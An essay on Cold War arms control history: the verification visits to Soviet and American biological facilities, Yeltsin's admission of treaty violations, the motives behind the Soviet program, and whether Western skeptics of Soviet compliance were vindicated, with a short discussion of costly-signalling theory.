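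A meeting in Moscow in October 1991 settled the arrangements, and a Soviet team that included Alibek arrived in the United States in December. The team chose to visit four places: the army's test ground at Dugway in Utah, its medical research institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the former weapons plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, and a contractor in Swiftwater, Pennsylvania, that made vaccines for the military. The first three had belonged to the American offensive program before 1969. A small British team went along to observe.

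Soviet visitors saw ruined storage bunkers and derelict filling lines at Pine Bluff, and partly dismantled test chambers at Fort Detrick. At Dugway they found working outdoor test grids. Kelly explains that the Americans used these for defensive trials connected with the Gulf War of 1990–91, and that the BWC allows such trials. The Soviets announced that the United States had suspended its program and could revive it. Kelly saw this as an obvious attempt to match the Western complaints.

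The claim was weak, since a rusting filling line is a poor way to keep a weapons program ready. But the American hosts at Dugway, like their Soviet counterparts, had dual-use equipment and were asking suspicious foreigners to accept that its purpose was defense. The Americans did have a large advantage, because Nixon's 1969 decision and much of its aftermath were on the public record, while Soviet hosts had nothing similar to show. The Soviet Union dissolved before the end of the month, so the government that had sent the team had little time to use its findings.

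### Yeltsin's admission

Yeltsin inherited both the program and the Western complaints about it. At the end of 1991 the Americans gave a summary of their evidence to Andrei Kozyrev, his foreign minister. Early in 1992 Yeltsin told the British and Americans privately that the Soviet Union had lied. On 11 April he issued a decree that banned offensive biological work in Russia. That year he also said publicly that the Soviet program had been offensive and had violated the BWC, which no earlier government in Moscow had admitted.

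Kelly believes that the visits encouraged this admission and influenced Yeltsin's decision to give up a right the Soviet Union had reserved under the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against the use of chemical and biological weapons. This was the right to answer a biological attack with biological weapons, which a country that had none would no longer need.

Carrying out the decree was harder. In February Yeltsin had set up a commission to oversee disarmament, under General Anatoly Kuntsevich. According to NTI, many of the officers who had run the Soviet program gained control of both the commission and Russia's biological defense program. These men had the most to hide. Yeltsin later complained that he could not find out what was happening. Until the mid-1990s, American compliance reports tended to credit him with good intentions.

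Western governments had made a similar allowance for Gorbachev, but Yeltsin had publicly admitted the violation, so he could not have gained by protecting the old denials. He also had the authority to dismiss the officers who ignored him, but he left most of them in place. He may have lacked interest more than power. Either way, his admission established that a violation had taken place but left disclosure of the details to the people who had committed it.

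### The trilateral statement

In August 1992 another defector told the West more about the institute where Pasechnik had worked. On 22 August Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, and Lawrence Eagleburger of the State Department sent another démarche. Senior American, British and Russian officials met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September, and on 14 September they issued a joint statement that began the trilateral process, a program of visits and talks meant to confirm that the weapons program had ended.

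In the statement, Russia said it had stopped offensive research, dismantled production lines, closed test facilities and dissolved the Defense Ministry department responsible for the program. It agreed to let visitors into any non-military biological site at any time, as long as they respected commercial secrets. Six working groups were to deal with issues such as exchanging scientists, converting plants to civilian use and sharing information about past programs. Kelly writes that none of this happened apart from the visits to civilian sites, because the negotiators were soon caught up in arguing over procedures for visits to military sites.

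The first event under the agreement was a Russian inquiry ordered by Yeltsin. A panel of senior academics spent 18 to 21 November 1992 at the Leningrad institute, in what was by then St Petersburg. British and American officials came as observers but ended up asking the questions while the Russian panel watched. The panel concluded that nothing improper was going on. The observers were frustrated by its superficial approach and by the work they saw continuing.

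The table lists all the rounds of visits that Kelly describes.

| Date | Visitors | Places |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | British and American | Lyubuchany, Obolensk, Koltsovo, Leningrad |
| December 1991 | Soviet | Dugway, Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff, Swiftwater |
| November 1992 | British and American observers | St Petersburg |
| October 1993 | British and American | Pokrov, Berdsk |
| January 1994 | British and American | Omutninsk, Obolensk |
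| February 1994 | Russian | Vigo, Indiana; Groton, Connecticut; Plum Island, New York |
| March 1994 | Russian | Liverpool |

For the later visits, the visiting side named the site 24 hours ahead and explained its concerns in writing. In practice the Russians often had a weekend to prepare, because travel was slow and the visitors gave notice on a Friday for a Monday visit. Kelly thought the government sites in Russia were clearly ready for the visitors. The visits to American companies, which had not expected foreign inspectors at all, came much closer to being a surprise.

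The visitors could see only four Russian sites in this round, so the definition of a site mattered a great deal. Berdsk and Omutninsk each shared their grounds with other organizations that interested the British and Americans. Pokrov had links with a nearby research institute, though its managers denied this. The Russians insisted on defining sites by legal ownership, so a neighboring building with a different owner counted as a separate site. They offered to open neighboring sites if the visitors gave up other places on their list.

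Even so, the visits to Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk produced the best physical evidence of the process. The teams saw large-scale production in buildings hardened against attack, test chambers, far stricter containment than current work required, and space for weapons-filling lines. A vaccine maker has no use for a weapons-filling line, so that space was harder to explain as civilian than a fermenter. Kelly says the evidence showed activity after 1975, when the BWC was in force.

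### How the process stopped

The return visits of 1994 caused trouble out of proportion to what the Russians learned. The Russians asked to see two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer. One, at Vigo, was a ruined plant that the United States had built during the Second World War to make anthrax weapons, and its equipment was plainly from the 1940s. The other, at Groton, was a working site, and Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it let the inspectors in only after Vice President Al Gore personally intervened. The drug industry's anger later contributed to American opposition to inspections under the BWC.

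The visit to Liverpool went better. The Russians suspected that a company there, Evans Medical, was making anthrax. It had packaged an anthrax vaccine, made elsewhere, for British troops in the Gulf War. The company let the inspectors see what they asked for, with advisers from two British ministries present, and Kelly says it easily showed that it had never done anything the treaty forbade. Kelly was a British official assessing a British company, so he was not neutral. But the case suggests that an innocent site can clear itself when its managers give inspectors access and their account matches what the inspectors find.

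In April 1994 the three sides met in London. The British and Americans gave a confidential account of their own old offensive programs, but the Russians gave no account of theirs. They proposed rules for future visits, known as the Rules of the Road, which would have limited each visit to two days, defined sites narrowly and required both sides to agree on a visit's objectives beforehand. Russian negotiators wanted all of this settled before anyone entered a military institute. They claimed that the lack of such rules had led the West to make false accusations.

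The Russians finally gave a presentation on the Soviet program at a meeting in Moscow that October, but it fell well short of what the British and Americans expected. The three countries also discussed laboratories they ran abroad. Russia wanted to see American military medical laboratories overseas, and the West was interested in sites in other former Soviet republics. They did not resolve the issue. When the diplomats met again in London in October 1995, they also disagreed about sites that had closed before 1975 and made no progress on the earlier disputes.

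The last step was an April 1996 letter from Yevgeny Primakov, the new Russian foreign minister, to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, who did not answer it. By then, Yeltsin had reportedly told President Clinton to stop raising the subject.

Russia bears most of the blame, because it kept setting new conditions for opening its military institutes and never opened them. But the unanswered letter fits Kelly's judgment that all the parties had lost the will to continue. Other problems in Russia looked easier to solve and drew attention away from the program, and a government determined to stall could count on that. Kelly regrets that the West did not resist reciprocity harder early on, but he concedes that reciprocity kept the talks alive, so a tougher line might have ended them sooner.

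### What a visit could prove

The visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of the places the teams saw and gave London and Washington more confidence in what he had said about the rest. They also produced evidence that the Soviet Union kept violating the treaty until 1991. Visitors could measure a building's capacity, check whether its equipment suited the work its managers described, and ask two people the same question. These methods worked well for catching lies about the past, because the buildings were still standing and the staff had not all learned the same story.

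A site visit cannot show that the work has ended, because a laboratory that has closed its weapons program may look the same to a visitor as one that has suspended it for a week. At Obolensk some equipment was gone by 1994, and Berdsk and Omutninsk had changed their products. But Russia's economy had collapsed, and Kelly thinks Obolensk turned to civilian work because it needed money. If so, the change was real but was weak evidence of the government's intentions. Many of the directors who had run the secret work were still in charge and could probably have restarted it.

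The visitors also had no complete account from Russia of how much the program had produced, where, and what had been done with it, so they could not check one for gaps. They relied instead on intelligence, chiefly from defectors, to know what to expect. Kelly admits that this could influence how they judged what they saw. By 2002, Western analysts disagreed over whether the program was active, dormant or beyond revival. Kelly thought it only "remotely possible" that Russia had truly ended it.

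Much of Kelly's pessimism came from not having seen the other sites. The trilateral visits covered only Biopreparat and a few plants connected with it, and he considered Biopreparat peripheral to the program.

### The dispute today

The army's three main institutes, at Kirov, Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk) and Sergiev Posad (formerly Zagorsk), have never opened to Western inspectors. American aid programs got visitors into many former Biopreparat institutes during the 1990s. But the US General Accounting Office reported in April 2000 that Russia had "consistently rebuffed" attempts to inspect the military ones, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. Two years later George W. Bush's administration declined to certify that Russia was complying with the BWC. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) notes that this decision held up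 American money for dismantling Russian weapons.

Russia has since gone back on Yeltsin's admission. Shortly before he returned to the presidency in 2012, Vladimir Putin said that Russia would develop new weapons using technologies that included genetics. Zilinskas thinks this statement and the continued secrecy could mean that a new offensive program is possible, but the mention of genetics in a list of future technologies is slight evidence for one.

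The United States goes further. The State Department has issued compliance reports since 1984, including *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). In the 2023 edition it alleged that "Russia maintains an offensive" biological weapons program, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Moscow rejects these reports. In April 2021 Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova complained of the "lack of any conclusive evidence" in that year's edition, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. American officials were right when they made the same charge in the 1980s without publishing proof, but they were wrong about yellow rain, so their record doesn't settle whether the current allegation is true.

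In October 2024 the Washington Post published the newest evidence, commercial satellite images of the army's virus institute at Sergiev Posad, the town Baker had visited with Shevardnadze. Construction there began soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet-era bioweapons lab in Russia*, the Post found ten new buildings with more than 250,000 square feet of space, many rooftop air-handling units, underground structures and heightened security. Experts told the Post that the layout suggested laboratories with the highest level of containment. LB.ua (2024), a Ukrainian news site, noted that there was no evidence that Russia had used biological weapons in Ukraine.

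The institute's commander has called it the "backbone" of the country's biological defense and said that it develops medical protection for troops and civilians. As at Sverdlovsk, satellite images cannot refute such a claim. But NTI notes that Russia has continued to state officially that it has "nothing new to declare", which is hard to reconcile with ten new buildings at a military biological institute.

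Russian officials also respond with accusations. In December 2022 the diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov said that Moscow was "fully and totally committed" to its treaty obligations, according to AFP's *Russia insists will not use biological weapons* (2022). That same month, at the BWC's Ninth Review Conference in Geneva, Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of violating the treaty. In *Diplomacy disrupted*, Sundelson, Gronvall and colleagues (2025) used the conference's recordings and documents to show that discussion of the Russian charges, which they consider false, took more than three hours and contributed to a "stunted" final document. The Russian Foreign Ministry has since said that it has gathered more material and will keep pressing the issue.

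## Why the program was started, and why Moscow doubted American restraint

From 1949, Soviet officials claimed that the United States had used biological weapons all over the world, most famously in Korea. Leitenberg calls every one of these charges a fabrication. Inside the secret program, the KGB told scientists something more plausible, that the Americans had only pretended to give up such weapons. How many people in Moscow believed this, and whether it influenced the decision to expand the program, is still unclear. FAS lists the motive for the expansion among the questions that Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not settle in their 900-page book.

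### What the Americans gave up

Nixon ended the American offensive program on 25 November 1969. Matthew Meselson told PBS's *Plague War* that a major argument in the papers sent to the president was that the United States was pioneering weapons that many other states, or even private groups, could use to destroy it, and that it did not need them because it had nuclear weapons. The announcement left open whether the ban covered toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Nixon extended the ban to them several months later, a change that Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits to Meselson. Between 1970 and 1972 the Americans destroyed their stocks in front of American and foreign reporters, and the government began turning former weapons laboratories over to the National Cancer Institute.

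The American renunciation of biological weapons looks like a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile aims would be unlikely to take because it gives up real advantage. Moscow may have thought the United States was giving up little, since it kept its nuclear weapons and, by its own reasoning, lost little security. Soviet planners also had particular reason to discount the destruction of American stocks. They had been building standby factories since the late 1950s and knew how quickly a country could replace what it had destroyed.

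### A visit in August 1972

In August 1972 the Americans let four Soviet officials, led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, tour some of the former weapons facilities. Zilinskas quotes Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, who wrote that Petrovsky complained at the press conference afterward about the "superficiality" of the visit. According to Wade, the conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the building much as the army had left it. He added that the Russians showed no sign of being impressed, and he wondered whether they suspected that the weapons research was continuing.

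Petrovsky had a point, since a tour of one former laboratory could show that work had stopped there but could not rule out work elsewhere, as British and American visitors to Soviet institutes found two decades later. However, his own ministry was one of the four main bodies in the Soviet program, and it is unclear how much he knew about it. If he knew a good deal, a favorable report on the Americans would have been inconvenient, and his complaint may be poor evidence of what he really thought.

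The visit also came months after the Central Committee had approved the expansion, so even a minister who came home convinced would have had to argue for reversing that decision.

### What the KGB told the scientists

Every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had been required to attend briefings where KGB officers said that the United States was doing offensive research and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some of the scientists found the talks slanted and thought they were a crude appeal to patriotic duty. Zilinskas thinks that military scientists and planners may have believed the KGB's claims, since almost everything they read came from state newspapers, government-printed journals or the intelligence services.

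According to the official Soviet story, the Americans had closed or converted their government laboratories and then moved the forbidden projects to universities and private companies. Visiting a closed laboratory could not disprove this. The alleged arrangement also closely resembled Biopreparat, whose builders could easily have imagined an American equivalent.

In a passage from his memoir that The New York Review of Books quotes, Alibek concluded that the most senior Soviet officials "must have known all along" that there was no serious American biological weapons program after 1969, reasoning that Soviet intelligence was very good and had found no real evidence of one. Zilinskas agrees that the heads of the KGB and of military intelligence, the GRU, would have seen the raw reports and known the truth. He adds that the GRU often gave the General Staff vastly exaggerated figures on American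 forces, which the generals then used to get money from the Politburo.

Both men are inferring what other people knew. Alibek was a student in 1971 and never served in the intelligence services. Their inference is strong for the 1980s, because by then Soviet agents had been looking for a hidden American program for more than a decade without finding one. It is weaker for 1970 and 1971, because some of the raw reports reaching Moscow then were false ones written by the Americans.

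### The American deception

From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army tried to mislead Soviet defense scientists by feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. Operation Shocker, one part of this effort, dealt mainly with chemical weapons but included some documents on a toxin. The Americans also used Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer they had recruited. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

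The messages sent before November 1969 exaggerated or distorted a real American program. After that, the operation became much more damaging, because the Americans used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that they were still running a secret offensive program while their president was publicly saying the opposite. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish" and says that other government agencies did not know about it. The National Security Council and the CIA found out early in 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of that year. It is unclear whether the Americans explained the change in a final message or just stopped, which would have left the false claim uncorrected.

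The deception is hard to dismiss because Zilinskas places the Soviet decision between 1969 and 1971, when the false messages were arriving. According to FAS, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 book and thought it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped.

Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He had found no mention of it in the Central Committee papers he had seen, and he had also interviewed former members of the Politburo's staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior scientists in the program. The two judgments are compatible, because a false report can strengthen a belief without changing what a government does.

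The evidence for the firmer judgment has gaps, though. The Central Committee papers date from 1986 to 1992, at least 15 years after the decision, and the people who wrote them had little reason to discuss old intelligence reports. His listed interviewees include no officers of the GRU, which received the false messages, or of the 15th Directorate, which would have used them.

In 1990 the two intelligence generals whom Alibek questioned could not name an active American weapons site, which gives Leitenberg's view some support. If the 1970 messages had been important to the Soviet case against the Americans, the generals might have mentioned them. But by then the Soviet authorities had executed Polyakov for spying, so they had reason to distrust anything he had passed on. The deception probably did not cause the expansion. It may still have helped the program's supporters win over doubters,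 but only the GRU's files could show whether it did.

### Fear of an American program

There is evidence that Soviet leaders were genuinely worried about American work before 1969. Zilinskas, citing Garthoff, describes a secret joint decree of 17 August 1967 in which the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers reviewed what they took to be an extensive and successful American chemical and biological program and called for corresponding Soviet preparations. Garthoff could not obtain the decree itself and found only a reference to it in an index of closed files. The American program was real in 1967, so the worry was reasonable, although the disinformation may have made the threat look larger.

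But fear alone doesn't explain the history of the program. Leitenberg points out that no other country had a biological weapons program when the Soviet Union started its own in 1928. The Soviet program stagnated in the late 1960s, when the American one was large and active, and expanded only after the Americans had stopped.

A more specific fear fits the timing of the decision better. Soviet officials knew their biology was backward and worried about what the Americans might do with genetic engineering. A 1970 article in a US Army journal for senior officers speculated about weapons that would harm some populations more than others. In the Soviet Union such an article would have signaled official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers read it that way. He also points to a 1977 article in which two retired Soviet generals claimed that the Americans had been working on genetic weapons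 "for a long time". It appeared six years too late to have influenced the decision, although the generals may have been repeating an older argument.

### Money for molecular biology

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in his mid-thirties, did more than any other scientist to turn this worry into a program. He had joined the Communist Party at 28, and in the early 1970s he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. According to Pasechnik, Ovchinnikov wrote a memorandum to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 urging it to use the new biology for weapons. He reportedly modeled it on a physicist's appeal to Stalin to build nuclear weapons, and he asked for a similar long-term commitment of state money.

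Alibek and Handelman describe how Ovchinnikov won people over. Few generals knew how far the country was already committed to biological weapons, and many of those who did were skeptical and preferred weapons that exploded. Ovchinnikov argued that the Soviet Union must not be behind the West in anything. He was soon giving private lectures on genetics to Brezhnev, who was nearly in awe of leading scientists. Alibek says Ovchinnikov approached the Defense Ministry in 1972, after the Central Committee's decision, so either Alibek has the year wrong or Ovchinnikov was still trying to persuade the generals after the leadership had agreed.

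Several scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons. He wanted political power and money for the laboratories he favored. Colleagues attributed to him the remark that the Central Committee would never pay for ten medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas isn't sure that Ovchinnikov said it.

The results fit this explanation. The secret edict of 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology, and an open one in 1974 promised support for biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. Five institutes of the Academy of Sciences, including Ovchinnikov's, received work under further joint decrees of 1973, 1981 and 1985. The current director of Ovchinnikov's institute still praises him for persuading the leadership, although the director calls the subject "biosecurity".

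But the witnesses may have given Ovchinnikov too much credit. Pasechnik never read the memorandum and knew about it only from friends in the Academy. Almost everyone who has talked about the decision was a scientist, and scientists were likely to notice another scientist's part in it. No general has given a comparable account. His ambitions also explain the program's turn to genetic engineering better than they explain the leadership's willingness to break a treaty to fund it.

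### Generals whom nobody checked

His main ally was General Smirnov, who had to defend the army's biological program against officers who thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Zilinskas, who has no record of the conversations, suggests that Smirnov answered them by saying the Americans had lied about closing their program.

The political leaders were unlikely to question such a claim. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior adviser on the General Staff, told American interviewers that Brezhnev was "very weak" on military decisions and trembled when an exercise required him to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Brezhnev let the minister of defense decide what the military needed. Vitaly Tsygichko, an analyst at a Soviet research institute, said that the General Staff also defined the threats that the weapons were supposed to meet. The same people could therefore describe an American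 program and ask for money to match it.

This explains why nobody tested the story about the Americans, but not why anyone wanted the weapons. Zilinskas concludes that the Politburo left the decision to the General Staff, yet he also writes that the Politburo decided in the end to expand the program. Both can be true if the Politburo approved a proposal that the military and the Academy had already prepared.

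### A one-sided advantage

Some observers see a simpler motive. Once the Americans had disarmed and other countries had signed the treaty, a state that secretly kept biological weapons would have a weapon its rivals lacked. The New York Review of Books describes the treaty as a chance for the Soviet authorities to gain a monopoly. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, also portrayed the Soviet signature as a cynical deception.

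In 1971 Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo that communists would have to "string along with the capitalists for a while" to get their credits and technology, while the Soviet Union continued its huge military programs and would be ready for a more aggressive foreign policy by the mid-1980s. He was answering critics of improved relations with Washington, so he had reason to sound tough. The quotation does not mention biological weapons, but Zilinskas offers it as a possible explanation of why Brezhnev welcomed the proposal.

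The secrecy is better evidence of the program's purpose. A government that fears a rival's weapons usually wants the rival to know that it can retaliate, because a weapon the rival doesn't know about can't deter it. Zilinskas notes that the Soviet Union gave up any deterrent value in return for the chance of surprise. Once it had signed the treaty, it could not possess the weapons openly, but a government interested mainly in deterrence could have refused to sign.

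Other evidence suggests that the leadership had no clear plan for exploiting a monopoly. Many generals were unenthusiastic, the army kept using older methods alongside the new ones, and no documented delivery system could reach the continental United States. When Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked former weapons scientists who the target was, a significant proportion said China, whose troops had fought Soviet forces on the border in 1969. China's huge population worried the General Staff regardless of American weapons research.

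The explanations overlap, but some are better supported than others. Scientists wanted money and status, Smirnov wanted to keep his program alive, and a leadership that rarely questioned its military approved the plan. The hope of an advantage probably made the plan attractive to Brezhnev. Real fear of the Americans explains less of the decision, although many people lower down may have felt it. Zilinskas does not list an American threat separately among his six factors behind the decision, but mentions it as something the scientists "claimed" when they asked for money.

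### Why real restraint did not reassure

The American renunciation could have weakened the Soviet program from within. Zilinskas thinks it may have encouraged the Soviet officers who considered biological weapons useless, since the strongest military power had apparently reached the same conclusion. But the claim that the Americans were cheating took this argument away from the officers, because it made the closing of the American laboratories look like part of the deception.

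American restraint therefore failed to reassure Moscow, although it was open and real. Reporters watched the destruction of the stocks, but Soviet officials decided what their colleagues would hear about it, and some of them had budgets to protect. Their claim that the Americans were breaking the rules also meant that Soviet scientists who believed it could see their own violation as a precaution to defend their country, whether or not the officers who briefed them believed it. American intelligence had made the claim easier to believe by sending Moscow a false confession.

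The renunciation encouraged the opposite mistake in the West. Christopher Davis, the British analyst who questioned Pasechnik, complained to PBS that people went to sleep once they had a treaty. He said a myth grew up that the Americans had abandoned biological weapons because they didn't work, so the Russians would not bother to develop them. Meselson also called the idea a myth, but thought it useful because people who believed it would be less tempted to make the weapons.

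## Did the discovery prove the skeptics right?

Some people in the West had never trusted the treaty or the Soviet government. During the 1980s, American senators, officials and commentators accused Moscow of cheating on its arms agreements and warned against relying on Gorbachev. Pasechnik showed that they had been right about biological weapons. But the skeptics made at least four claims, and the secret germ program supports some more than others.

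The skeptics' oldest claim was that Moscow broke any treaty that other countries could not check. At his first press conference, in 1981, Reagan said that Soviet leaders "reserve unto themselves the right to commit any crime, to lie, to cheat". In his *Letter from Steve Symms to the President* (1985), written shortly before Reagan first met Gorbachev in Geneva, Senator Symms alleged two new Soviet violations of each of three agreements: the two SALT accords on long-range nuclear weapons and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

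Other skeptics suspected that Gorbachev's offers were a ruse. In *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* (1989), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Richard Fisher complained that Moscow had been working on missile defenses long before Reagan proposed an American system. A more cautious opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1990) concluded that Gorbachev's government was "capable of sharp practices and bad-faith negotiating".

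A milder doubt was that Gorbachev meant well but could not control his military. Ambassador Matlock, who was no hard-liner, came close to this view in May 1990 when he described Gorbachev as embattled. Soviet officials sometimes encouraged the idea because it excused them.

The last claim was that an agreement nobody can verify is worthless. Henry Hyde, a Republican congressman, came close to saying this in *The SS-23 Issue* (1990), where he wrote of "the verification problems endemic to future arms control". The treaty he was discussing already had inspectors, so he would presumably have expected even less from one without them.

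Hyde and the Los Angeles Times writer were reacting to Soviet missiles that had turned up in Eastern Europe, not to Biopreparat, since London and Washington were keeping Pasechnik's evidence secret.

### What Moscow did with its other weapons

The clearest Soviet violation apart from the germ program was a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar in the interior could help direct a defense against missiles. American intelligence found the radar in 1983. It stood about 750 kilometers from the Mongolian border, the nearest one, and faced northeast across some 4,000 kilometers of Soviet land, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website.

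Moscow said that the Krasnoyarsk radar tracked objects in space. But it was almost identical to radars that Soviet officials acknowledged were for early warning, and it closed the last gap in their coverage. The National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* sets out a Soviet countercharge that the Americans had put a new radar in Greenland, outside American territory. That complaint may have been fair, but it did not explain the Krasnoyarsk radar.

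When the Soviet side refused at a Geneva meeting in August 1988 to dismantle the radar, the United States declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until it was gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The Soviets stopped construction that October and offered to turn the station into a space research center. In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to Bush that he would take it down without conditions. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, which he compared in size to the Egyptian pyramids, was "an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Pasechnik asked for asylum in Paris at about the same time.

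Hyde was worried about the SS-23 missile, also known as the Oka. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their land-based missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,400 miles. In October 1989 Moscow declared that it had destroyed its SS-23s. In March 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping some of its own, and Washington learned that Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them too.

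Soviet officials said they had handed over the missiles before signing the treaty, which covered only American and Soviet weapons. American officials thought this was probably true but still accused Moscow of bad faith, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. In 1987 Soviet negotiators had insisted that West Germany give up its American-made Pershing missiles, though those too belonged to an ally. Bulgaria and Slovakia still had their SS-23s in 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997).

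The closest parallel to Biopreparat was Novichok, a new generation of nerve agents. In September 1989 Baker and Shevardnadze agreed in Wyoming to exchange data on chemical weapons stockpiles, but the Soviet Union did not disclose its research on the new agents. The omission probably broke no treaty, because diplomats were still negotiating the ban on chemical weapons and the exchange concerned stockpiles. But it protected an advanced weapon while Moscow was taking credit for openness about older ones. As with Biopreparat, an insider revealed the secret: the chemist Vil Mirzayanov, after the Soviet collapse.

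The army also moved thousands of tanks and guns east of the Ural Mountains before Gorbachev signed the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The treaty's limits applied only west of the Urals, so the army did not have to destroy the weapons it had moved.

But Gorbachev also gave up a great deal in full view of foreigners. The best-documented example is the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach all of Western Europe. In May 1991 American inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy the last of its 654 SS-20s, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (2019).

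| Weapon | What Moscow did | How outsiders found out | Did it break a treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germ weapons | Expanded a secret program | Defectors | Yes, the BWC |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Built it deep inland, then dismantled it | American intelligence found it | Yes, the ABM Treaty |
| SS-23 missiles | Scrapped its own but left some with allies | East Germany announced it | Probably not |
| Novichok | Left it out of a data exchange | A chemist went public | Probably not |
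| Tanks | Moved thousands beyond the Urals | The movement was too large to hide | No |
| SS-20 missiles | Destroyed all 654 | Inspectors watched | No |

Only the germ program and the radar were plain violations. With the SS-23s, Novichok and the tanks, Soviet officials used gaps in the agreements to keep what they wanted.

### Did Moscow break whatever nobody could check?

The skeptics were right about both biological weapons and the Siberian radar, and they understated the biological weapons violation. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press article in the CIA's files, reports that the space scientist Robert Jastrow called the radar a "direct, literal" breach. Shevardnadze eventually agreed with him.

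But Jastrow also considered the radar the most serious breach since 1972, though for most of that time the Soviet Union had been running an illegal biological weapons program with tens of thousands of employees. Symms and Jastrow focused on missiles and radars, which satellites could photograph. Even the Defense Intelligence Agency, which made a public charge about germ weapons, tied it to yellow rain.

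The skeptics also accused Moscow of things it had not done. The lasers at Sary Shagan, which the Reagan administration had said might be able to attack satellites, turned out to be equivalent to ordinary industrial lasers. The staff had tried to bounce a beam off a satellite but never succeeded.

The radar also counts against the skeptics' rule. The ABM Treaty had no inspectors, but satellites could show where a radar stood and which way it faced. Moscow still broke the treaty by building a radar 30 stories high, so it did not cheat only where it could expect to escape notice. Outside checks made more difference to how long a violation lasted than to whether it happened. The Americans found the radar in 1983, and Soviet workers began taking it down in 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). The germ program went on for at least 15 years after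 the BWC came into force, and other governments had good evidence to confront Moscow with only after a defector supplied it.

### Were Gorbachev's offers a ruse?

Anyone can offer to disarm, and a leader planning to cheat has good reason to sound friendly. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed a theory of when a friendly act should still persuade a suspicious rival, and he applied it to Gorbachev. The theory depends on costly signals, which are persuasive because the state sending them gives up a real advantage. *Do States Play Signaling Games?* (Walsh 2007) explains the theory clearly.

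Kydd imagines two states that can each cooperate or cheat. A benign state likes mutual cooperation best, while a hostile state would rather cheat a partner that cooperates. Each does worst when it cooperates and the other cheats, and neither knows which kind the other is. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) illustrates these preferences with numbers. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from cheating a cooperative partner, 0 if both cheat and −1 if it alone cooperates. For a hostile state, the first two numbers are swapped.

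Suppose a benign state believes the other state is benign with probability *t*, and expects a benign state to cooperate and a hostile one to cheat. On average, cooperating is worth 2*t* − (1 − *t*), or 3*t* − 1, and cheating is worth *t*, so cooperating is better only when *t* is above one half. If two benign states each put *t* at 40 percent, both will cheat, although both would have preferred a deal.

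Kydd's solution is to begin with a smaller deal. Each state chooses whether to cooperate, sees what the other did, and then decides about the larger deal. If the first deal is trivial, a hostile state will cooperate to win trust and cheat later, when more is at stake. But it must also be small enough that a benign state will dare to take it.

With the payoffs above, how much the first step must matter depends on the initial level of trust. If each side sees a one-in-four chance that the other is benign, the first step must matter between half as much as the final deal and just as much. At one in ten, it must matter between a fifth and a quarter as much. Kydd concludes that a suitable first step always exists, however deep the distrust. His offensive realist critics reply that real governments are unlikely to find it, and the narrow range at one in ten gives their objection some support.

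Yoder and Haynes tested the theory by having people play the game in a laboratory. As Kydd had predicted, cooperative gestures built trust best when the first round's stakes were moderate. But the players cooperated much less often than the theory predicts, even when both were benign, and low initial trust did more damage. Another experiment, *Quick on the Draw*, found that Americans believe hostile signals more readily than friendly ones. Participants saw mobilizing a small part of an army as a credible threat, but did not see withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory.

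Kydd's account fits much of what happened in Washington. According to Walsh, Kydd found that Gorbachev's 1985 proposals to stop nuclear tests and missile deployments, which involved neither sacrifice nor risk, barely changed American opinion. Opinion moved when Gorbachev accepted the American demand to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, left Afghanistan, unilaterally cut his conventional forces and let the Communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021) studied nine Soviet attempts at reassurance and concluded that Americans believed them when Soviet leaders made themselves politically vulnerable at home.

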